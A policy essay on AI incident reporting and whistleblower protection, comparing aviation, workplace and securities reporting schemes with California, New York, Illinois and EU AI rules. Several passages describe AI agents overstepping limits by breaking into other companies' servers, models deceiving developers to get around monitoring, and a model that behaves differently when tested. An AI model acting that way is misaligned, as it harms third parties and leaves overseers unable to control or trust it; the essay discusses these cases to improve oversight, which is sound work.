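On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

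The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a program for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read each report, can call the reporter for details, and then remove identifying information. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and publish many of the anonymized accounts in a database.

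FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way. If it does, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license, provided that:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it involved no accident or crime and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
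- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty, often for mistakes it would otherwise never have heard about. In return, NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year recently.

These reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but NASA warns that they cannot show how common it is. People choose whether to file, and the immunity gives them a particular reason to do so when they think someone else may have noticed the incident. For example, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar has recorded it.

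The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, relies on compulsory reports from named employers. Before 2015, employers had to report deaths, and accidents that put at least three workers in the hospital. Since January 1, 2015, they have had to report every work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours, and every death within eight. They do not have to report near misses. Reporting an injury brings no immunity and may lead to an inspection.

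In the first year of the reporting requirement, employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations. OSHA could not inspect every site, so in about six out of ten cases it asked the employer to investigate the cause and explain what it would fix.

OSHA estimated, partly from injury compensation claims, that employers might be failing to report half or more of severe injuries. Some small employers did not know they had to report, and others probably thought they were unlikely to be caught. Under-reporting is common in workplace safety. In a 2006 study, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues found that the government's main survey of employers missed between 61 and 68 percent of work injuries and illnesses in Michigan.

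A hospital admission is easy to recognize as a reportable event because a doctor decides on it and the hospital keeps a record. AI incidents are harder to recognize, and often only the developer has the records. But OSHA oversees millions of workplaces, while the AI laws cover a handful of large companies with legal departments. Companies that don't know the rule should therefore be a much smaller problem for an AI regulator than companies that disagree about what it covers.

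### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that firms report. Suppose firms report 40 percent of 100 incidents in one year and 60 percent of 80 incidents the next. Reports rise from 40 to 48 even though incidents have fallen by a fifth. Changing the definition of a reportable incident has a similar effect. When OSHA began to require a report for one hospitalized worker instead of three, the number of reports was bound to jump, however safe the workplaces were.

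When incident reports increase, regulators can use their severity to help judge whether safety has worsened or firms have become more willing to report. Firms find serious incidents hard to hide, so greater willingness to report should mostly add reports of minor incidents. If reports of serious incidents rise just as fast, safety has probably worsened.

A second list of incidents gives a better estimate. Say developers report n₁ incidents, the regulator learns of n₂ from other sources, and m appear on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the total number of incidents is roughly

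n₁ × n₂ / m.

If developers report 40 incidents, a second list contains 30, and 20 are on both, the estimated total is 60. Developers have then reported about two-thirds of all incidents, and about ten are on neither list. Rosenman and colleagues used this method for their higher estimate. It tends to underestimate the total when conspicuous incidents are on both lists and obscure ones are on neither, which is likely with AI.

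Reporting rules also need to define what counts as a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. If a thousand copies of an agent exploit the same flaw, a regulator could record one incident or a thousand. Comparisons between companies will mean little until regulators agree on how to count.

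A regulator that treats every rise in reports as bad news gives firms a reason to report less. An AI developer that reports several minor incidents a year may well be safer than one that reports none.

### What counts as an AI incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents." The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

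- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

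New York and Illinois use the same definition. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, and the second requires harm above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only deception can be reportable before harm occurs.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and copies confidential files, but injures nobody, touches no model weights, and causes far less than $1 billion in damage. Losing control of the agent counts only if someone is injured. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment itself, at least at first. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law's reporting threshold as high, and reports that advocates of stricter rules want it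 low enough to cover cases like the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

The three states also do not require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt. This is hard to justify, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the authorities would want to know before that happens.

The European rules are broader in some respects. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. An agent's break-in at another company would probably qualify if serious enough. But a developer might argue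 that this category covers only breaches of its own systems, or that an unreleased model is outside the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or development before they reach the market.

| Event | Reportable in California, New York and Illinois? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company and injures nobody | Usually not | Probably, if the breach is serious |
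| A thief copies a model's weights, with no injury so far | No | Yes |
| A model helps a user kill three people | Usually not | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no harm so far | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Not unless it leads to a listed harm or breach |
| A safeguard stops working for a month, with no known harm | No | No |

The last row is the closest equivalent to most of the reports NASA receives. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts events that nearly caused harm as incidents, but the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm.

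The less often near misses turn into disasters, the more evidence regulators lose by ignoring them. If each break-in by an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a reportable injury, an average of 99 harmless break-ins will happen before the first one that the developer must report. Investigating any of those 99 could have revealed how the agent got out.

Copying the ASRS would be difficult, though. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so removing a name from a report usually protects its author. With only a few frontier developers, readers might identify the company from a description of the model or the test. The FAA's immunity also protects individuals from losing a license, whereas the AI laws require companies to report. But AI developers share the problem that led to the ASRS, because a model's way of escaping one developer's test environment may work in another's, and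 competitors have little reason to warn each other.

### Deadlines, recipients and follow-up

The deadlines for AI developers range from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
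| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The developer becomes aware of the incident | European AI Office |

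The EU deadlines, which METR summarizes, depend on the type of harm and not on how urgent the danger is. A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a cybersecurity breach. This makes some sense if the main purpose is to stop an attack in progress, since the police and hospitals will usually know about a death already, though they may not know that an AI model contributed to it.

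The 24-hour reports in the American laws have a different weakness, because they go to whichever authority suits the incident, which may not be the office that oversees AI safety. A developer in California could warn the police within a day but not tell the Office of Emergency Services until two weeks later. Police who know how to protect a building may not be able to tell whether the same model is dangerous elsewhere.

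Federal law could also keep incident reports from reaching California. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, even if the federal rule sends no reports to California. This would spare developers from reporting twice, but the state would not receive the reports without an arrangement to share them.

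The first report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) have the same provision.

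Voluntary follow-up works poorly when the first report is due quickly. After 72 hours a developer may know what its model did but have little idea why, and knowing why would help prevent a recurrence. The European code handles this better by requiring follow-up, so a regulator can ask for a quick warning and still get a fuller account later. According to METR, developers must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend.

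The FAA protects pilots who report incidents, but none of the AI laws gives developers similar protection. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but the report may expose the developer to a fine of up to the same amount for breaking its own safety framework. In Europe, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still fine the developer for the underlying failure.

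As with data feeds, a firm has little reason to hide an event that carries no penalty. Immunity for a catastrophe would be indefensible, and the FAA does not offer it for accidents. Limited immunity could cover unintentional incidents that injured nobody and that the firm reported promptly. The public would lose little by this if the regulator would not otherwise have learned of most of them.

None of these authorities appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received, and the state laws do not yet require one. The first reports with anonymized, aggregated information are due from January 1, 2027 in California, from 2028 in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through public-records requests, because all three states exempt them from disclosure.

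California's figures may be hard to interpret when they appear. The count could be zero even in a year when agents broke into several companies and developers reported everything the law required. Summaries may also have to leave out details that would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. With so few developers, these omissions could remove much of what other developers might have learned.

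### A clock that starts with discovery

Every deadline in the table begins when the developer finds out. The time from the start of an incident until the regulator hears of it is therefore

time to discovery + time allowed for the report.

Suppose a developer takes 60 days to notice that an agent has been getting around its controls, then reports at the deadline. The report would reach California after 75 days, under its 15-day deadline, and New York after 63, under its 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadline saves 12 days, while better monitoring that halved the time to discovery would save 30 days in either state.

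Some incidents are never discovered, so the deadline for reporting them never starts. In the earlier example of a developer that monitors 95 percent of activity, the monitors still miss 43 percent of serious problems. Unless someone finds these problems another way, the developer never has to report them.

The duty to report falls most heavily on the developers that monitor their models most closely. A company that improves its monitoring will discover more incidents, have to file more reports and face more questions, while a competitor that looks less carefully will appear to have a better record. The reporting deadline therefore discourages monitoring, although companies still have other reasons to do it, including the fear of a disaster.

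The wording of the trigger affects when a developer must report. SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident, so a developer might claim that it had not discovered one until its lawyers decided whether the event met the definition. New York and Illinois leave less room for this claim. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In New York, they start either then or when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York's law would be clearer if it specified that the earlier date counts.

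Both versions still require the developer to have learned the facts. American health-privacy rules go further and treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of almost any employee or agent counts, so the reporting period begins when a technician notices a breach, even if the legal department has not heard about it. Under such a rule, an AI developer that ignored its own alerts for a month would already be late in reporting the incident.

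However, someone has to decide what reasonable diligence means, usually after the event. This is easier for hospitals, which have decades of practice to compare, than for AI developers, which are still working out how to monitor their agents. A rule that directly required a specific standard of monitoring would be easier to check in advance.

The European code requires developers to track and document serious incidents as well as report them. According to act legal, the Commission reasoned that evidence about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time the developer learns of it. Developers must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents to the developer. These reports matter because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors,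 reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study covered production incidents in commercial services, and a model that is actively hiding its behavior might be harder for either people or monitors to notice.

In August 2026, after disclosing that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add a monitoring requirement to SB 53, a state AI safety law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents." By serious incidents, OpenAI meant conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around the developer's internal controls.

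The proposal directly addresses the discovery problem at a stage when customers are not yet using the model and so cannot report what it does. A developer that failed to monitor a training run could break the law even if it had discovered nothing. However, the monitoring request is narrow. It covers break-ins at other organizations but not, for example, an agent that tampers with its developer's own training code. It also does not mention models that have finished training and are doing everyday work inside the company.

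A developer can have a duty to monitor for incidents without a duty to report them. If California adopted OpenAI's monitoring request but kept its current definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an agent's break-in at another company on the day it happened and still not have to report it to the state. In a September 2026 order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents. The recommendations that followed in November call for wider reporting and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a 48-hour deadline.

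## Whistleblowers inside the firm

An AI developer that discovers a problem usually decides in private whether the law requires a report. Employees who took part in that decision, or argued against it, can tell the regulator what the company did not report. They also tend to learn of failures early, so the detection lag may depend mostly on how long they hesitate before telling someone who can act.

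Insiders can explain the events behind the figures in a data feed. Suppose a developer's figures show that it monitored 80 percent of its agents' activity for ten days, instead of the usual 98. The cause could be a software fault, but an engineer may know that a manager switched off a monitor to finish a training run on time, that the head of the monitoring team objected in writing, and that the true figure was nearer 60 percent because someone had left several agents out of the total. The regulator needs proof of a repair if the cause was a software fault, but after a deliberate shutdown it also needs to know what else the same managers have overruled.

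*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines who first exposed 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Based on about 800 news articles per case, it found that employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 7 percent.

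The employees' share is probably an underestimate, because when an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the study may have credited the journalist. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered or that companies stopped before the public heard of them.

### What an employee risks

An employee who considers reporting a problem has to weigh the chance of being believed, the likely cost of reprisal, and any reward. Let p be the chance that a report leads to action, B the value the employee places on stopping the failure, and R a reward that depends on the report's success. Let s be the chance of reprisal and C its cost. Reporting is then worthwhile if

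p(B + R) > sC.

Suppose an engineer could lose $1 million in company shares, with a 50 percent chance of reprisal and a 20 percent chance that the report leads to action. For reporting to be worthwhile, the value the engineer places on the outcome (B) and the reward (R) must together exceed $2.5 million. An anonymous channel that cut the chance of reprisal to 10 percent would lower this threshold to $500,000. A regulator that acted on half of such reports would instead lower it to $1 million. With a $300,000 reward alone, the engineer would still have to value the outcome at $2.2 million. These figures are illustrative, and few people put a price on preventing a disaster, but the example shows that a reward may matter less than anonymity or a responsive regulator.

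The whistleblowers whom researchers have studied often report reprisals. In 45 percent of the employee cases Dyck and colleagues examined, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure, or had their duties significantly changed, though this group included only 17 people.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private people sue companies for defrauding the government. In more than a third of the cases, employees alleged that they had lost their jobs, and in about 16 percent they alleged harassment. In 21 percent, the company did not retaliate. By the employees' account, the company ignored the problem in most cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent.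 However, employees whose companies fixed the problem had less reason to sue, so these figures probably make companies look worse than they are.

The study also compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was about 7 to 9 percent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500. The study used the median income of each person's neighborhood as a measure of their income, so it might not detect a pay cut if the whistleblower did not move.

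The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the estimated loss. But that average includes both whistleblowers who won and those who lost. Companies settled only 30 percent of the lawsuits in Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), an earlier paper on the same law, so most whistleblowers probably bore the loss and received little or nothing.

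### Whether rewards bring better information

The False Claims Act gives successful whistleblowers between 15 and 30 percent of the money the government recovers. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for some other differences between industries. Legal protection without a reward seemed to do less. They found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, although their data covered only a few years after it passed.

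A comparison between industries cannot rule out every other explanation. Health-care fraud, for example, may be easier for employees to see because it often leaves false bills that many people handle. Dey and colleagues ran a stronger test, using the fact that American federal courts are grouped into regions, each with an appeals court whose rulings bind the courts below it. Three such rulings, at different times, increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain from a lawsuit. They compared more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, before and after the rulings, in regions with and without a change.

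Higher rewards brought 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average claim, which the researchers read as a sign that the claims deserved more work. The share of lawsuits that the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent.

The shares of cases joined and settled rose slightly with higher rewards, but they should have fallen if those rewards had attracted mainly weak claims. This answers part of the critics' argument that money attracts people with weak claims, who waste the time of regulators and companies, although the 30 percent settlement rate suggests that many claims are weak. The study compares larger rewards with smaller ones, so it cannot show what would happen if a regulator introduced rewards where there had been none.

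Rewards may also deter misconduct by making companies fear that their own staff will report them. According to Chicago Booth, Lee found that state false-claims laws reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent, and that the SEC's whistleblower program had a similar effect. The SEC program also strengthened protection from retaliation, so the rewards may not explain all of its effect. Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimates that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements saved Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud.

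All of this evidence concerns fraud, where a successful case brings in money that can be used to pay the informant. A case about a safety failure that has not yet hurt anyone may not bring in any money for a reward.

### Half a regulator's tips from two people

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the year to September 2026. That is about one award for every 400 tips, although most of the awards relate to tips from earlier years.

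The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people have something to report. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's tips to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields, a law firm, gives comparable figures for 2023.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
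| 2023 | about 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

The total rose by almost 40 percent between 2023 and 2024, but tips from everyone else did not rise. The next year the total rose by 8 percent, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. A regulator should therefore count the people who send tips as well as the tips.

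The SEC's experience also shows a limit of the False Claims Act evidence, which comes from lawsuits rather than tips. Filing a lawsuit takes a lawyer, time and money, which discourages people with weak claims, but sending a tip takes almost none of these, and writing one is getting easier. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence. The SEC can exclude people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it excluded five in 2025, but this penalty does little about bad tips from people who never claim an award.

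A reward based on the size of the penalty creates another problem, because an informant may gain by waiting while the misconduct grows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. An AI regulator that offered rewards would need the same rule, since delay could do far more harm than it does in securities cases.

### Going around the company

Critics also worry that rewards lead employees to go straight to the regulator when their managers could have fixed the problem faster. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem internally did not fall after rewards increased. But the study had no data on complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so it cannot show whether employees raised fewer problems internally overall.

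Employees who bypass their managers may also have good reason to. In the 2019 paper, about half of whistleblowers had reported internally first. They were less likely to do so at companies with weak governance, and those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Requiring employees to report internally first would therefore do the most damage at the companies that most need outside scrutiny. The SEC instead lets employees report to it directly, but may give them a larger award if they also used the company's own system.

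Companies whose employees report more problems internally seem to have fewer legal problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to Ethical Systems' summary, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1 percent less in settlements. Companies with higher hotline use also had fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor.

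These are correlations, and well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with rapid growth, weak governance or weak internal controls used their hotlines less. That should concern regulators of frontier AI developers, which are growing very quickly. As with incident reports, few hotline reports may be a bad sign, because employees may not trust the hotline.

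### Which AI employees the laws protect

An engineer at an AI company has to know which law applies, because the laws differ considerably in what they let the engineer report and to whom. The last entry in the table, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

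| Law | People it protects | What they can report | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues in the same group who have power to investigate or correct the problem |
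| California's general labor code | Any employee | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Any employee | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members, and in some cases supervisors at a company under contract with the employer |
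| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2, 2026, or conduct that defeats their purpose | Employers, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | Employers, federal agencies and Congress |

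SB 53's own protection is narrow. It covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who runs the computing cluster and notices that an agent has gained access to systems it should not have. California's general labor code fills much of this gap because it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. That includes breaches of SB 53, so the engineer could safely report that the company had ignored its own published safety framework.

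Protection also depends on who receives the warning. An employee who knew that an incident report was misleading might write to the Office of Emergency Services, which had received the report, but SB 53 does not list that office among the recipients of protected warnings about danger. The labor code would still protect the employee if they could point to a breach of law. Otherwise, the only safe recipients outside the company would be the attorney general or a federal authority.

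Illinois protects more people and gives them more ways to report, including to the board. But it mainly protects people who work in Illinois, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California. Similarly, an engineer in San Francisco can send information to European officials, but if the engineer is fired for it, European law would probably do little to get the job back.

SB 53 leaves a larger gap by protecting only employees, not contractors. AI companies hire outside firms to test models, label data and review flagged conversations, and those firms' workers may see failures before regular staff do. The European directive covers contractors, and the federal bill would too.

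### Confidentiality agreements and replies to informants

Legal protection does little to help employees who believe a contract forbids them from speaking. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they did not promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

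The SEC bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about possible violations. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. It also requires developers to tell those employees about their rights. An AI regulator could go further and ask each developer for copies of its standard employment and exit agreements. This would be quick and would not require any employee to complain first.

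Informants also need replies. An employee who hears nothing for six months cannot tell whether the regulator is investigating or has discarded the report, and colleagues who learn of the silence will expect the same treatment. Staying in contact also helps the regulator, which may need to ask the informant which log file to request. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, send the informant monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. It does not require the attorney general to send similar updates. Under the European directive, employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

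The European AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports anonymously in any official EU language, then return to a secure inbox to read updates and answer questions. The inbox lets the regulator ask follow-up questions, which is often impossible with anonymous tips. A state attorney general could copy the tool at modest cost.

### What a reward would have to pay

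None of these laws requires a reward for AI safety information. An employee might still qualify for one under an existing program if the company had also misled investors or defrauded the government, but many safety failures involve neither.

The SEC's formula for whistleblower rewards would not work well in California. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at that amount. Even without the threshold, the largest possible reward for one violation would be $300,000, or 30 percent of the maximum fine. A senior engineer might have several million dollars in shares at stake, and would receive the reward only if the state won its case.

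Where informants receive a share of the fine, larger fines would mean larger rewards. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, and an informant who received 10 percent would get $60 million. But the EU's whistleblower directive does not require member states to pay rewards. A jurisdiction with low fines could instead pay informants from a fixed fund, basing the amount on how serious and well documented the failure was. It could then also reward people who report a danger before it causes harm.

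The evidence gives some reason to try paying whistleblowers, but regulators should first protect them and respond to their reports. A regulator with few staff may not be able to handle the extra tips that rewards attract. If it rarely acts on good information, a reward that depends on action gives insiders little incentive to report.

### Danger without a breach of law

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and argues that the company should not yet let it write code for internal systems. Managers consider the evidence and disagree. Their decision breaks no law and does not violate the company's safety framework, which does not mention this kind of behavior. The researcher still thinks the decision could lead to disaster.

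In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

California has since closed part of that gap. The researcher in the example could tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger without claiming that the company had broken any law, provided the danger met the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team who had the same evidence would not have this protection, nor would a safety researcher who foresaw ten deaths, which is below the threshold. Illinois law and New York's general labor law protect both kinds of report. The federal bill would also cover a company's failure to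 respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, which fits the example more closely than a rule about breaches does.

Federal law gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law could be protected from dismissal but still face a trade-secret claim for sharing the test results that prove it.

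The regulator also has to decide what to do with such a report. It cannot fine a company for a lawful decision, and informed people disagree about how dangerous AI systems are. The researcher may be right, or may have lost a reasonable argument. A sensible first step is to request the test results, the written objection and the managers' reply, and then ask someone independent to read them. These documents may reveal a breach. For example, if the company has publicly described the risk as low while its own tests suggest otherwise, it may have broken SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

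Even if there is no breach, the regulator can use an employee's report to decide which questions to ask next quarter and to identify a gap in the framework or the law. If several employees at different companies report the same danger, the gap is probably worth closing. To use reports this way, the regulator needs the power to ask questions without first alleging a violation.

### Anonymity in a small team

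The details of a tip can identify the person who sent it, even if the hotline doesn't record a name. If a tip describes a manager overruling an objection at a meeting that only eight people attended, the company has at most eight suspects. It can also check who opened a document, and AI developers generally keep close records of access to sensitive files. SB 53 adds to the problem by giving its strongest protection to safety staff, who may be a small part of the company. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, but a report of a specific failure reveals much more about its sender than a general letter reveals about its signatories.

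A regulator can reduce the risk of exposing an informant by concealing what prompted its questions. Under the False Claims Act, the court keeps a whistleblower's new lawsuit secret from the company while the Justice Department investigates. If a tip concerns one afternoon, an AI regulator could ask for all the monitoring records from a three-month period. It could also make regular requests without a tip. If nine in ten requests are routine, a company has little reason to suspect an informant when it receives a request. This works only if the regulator has enough staff to read what it asks for and if urgent requests look the same as the others.

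Anonymous tips are less credible because their senders risk less, so the regulator should use them mainly to find evidence. The regulator does not have to trust an employee who names the right log file if it can obtain and read the file.

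## Complaints and outside observers

People outside a company sometimes notice failures that nobody inside has seen or wants to report, though they can rarely tell a regulator which internal records to examine. These outsiders include customers, people who never used the company's product but were harmed by the company, and watchdogs or researchers who check its public claims. Each group knows different things and has different reasons to stay silent.

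| Outsider | What they can notice | Why a regulator may not hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Bad service, wrong refusals, odd behavior by the product | A weak safeguard may suit them |
| People harmed without being customers | Damage to their health, property or computers | They may not know who caused it |
| Watchdogs and researchers | Contradictions between published documents, and flaws in products they can test | The company keeps most of the evidence private |

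### Errors that please the customer

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether a customer should get some benefit, such as a medical procedure or a residence permit. The official has imperfect evidence about whether the customer qualifies, but the customer knows. If the official wrongly refuses the benefit, the customer complains and a superior may investigate and reverse the decision, but if the official wrongly grants it, the customer stays silent.

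Officials also learn that they can avoid an investigation by approving requests. Prendergast (2001), in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, found signs of similar behavior in the Los Angeles police, where officers appear to have responded to tighter oversight by doing less to fight crime. Doing less reduces complaints because suspects whom the police leave alone have no arrest to complain about.

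AI developers face a similar temptation to reduce complaints by loosening their safeguards. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 500 harmless requests in a month and wrongly helps with 500 dangerous ones. If 2 percent of the wrongly refused customers complain, the regulator receives ten complaints, all about refusals. The developer then loosens its safeguards, and the model wrongly refuses only 100 harmless requests but helps with 900 dangerous ones. Complaints drop to two, so a regulator that ranked developers by complaints would conclude that this one had improved.

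In Prendergast's model, superiors respond by ignoring some valid complaints and investigating more cases in which nobody complained, so that officials can no longer avoid scrutiny by granting requests. Under some assumptions, an agency that does this investigates more often than it otherwise would but corrects fewer errors. An AI regulator could adopt only the second measure by having testers examine requests that the model granted, especially those close to dangerous subjects.

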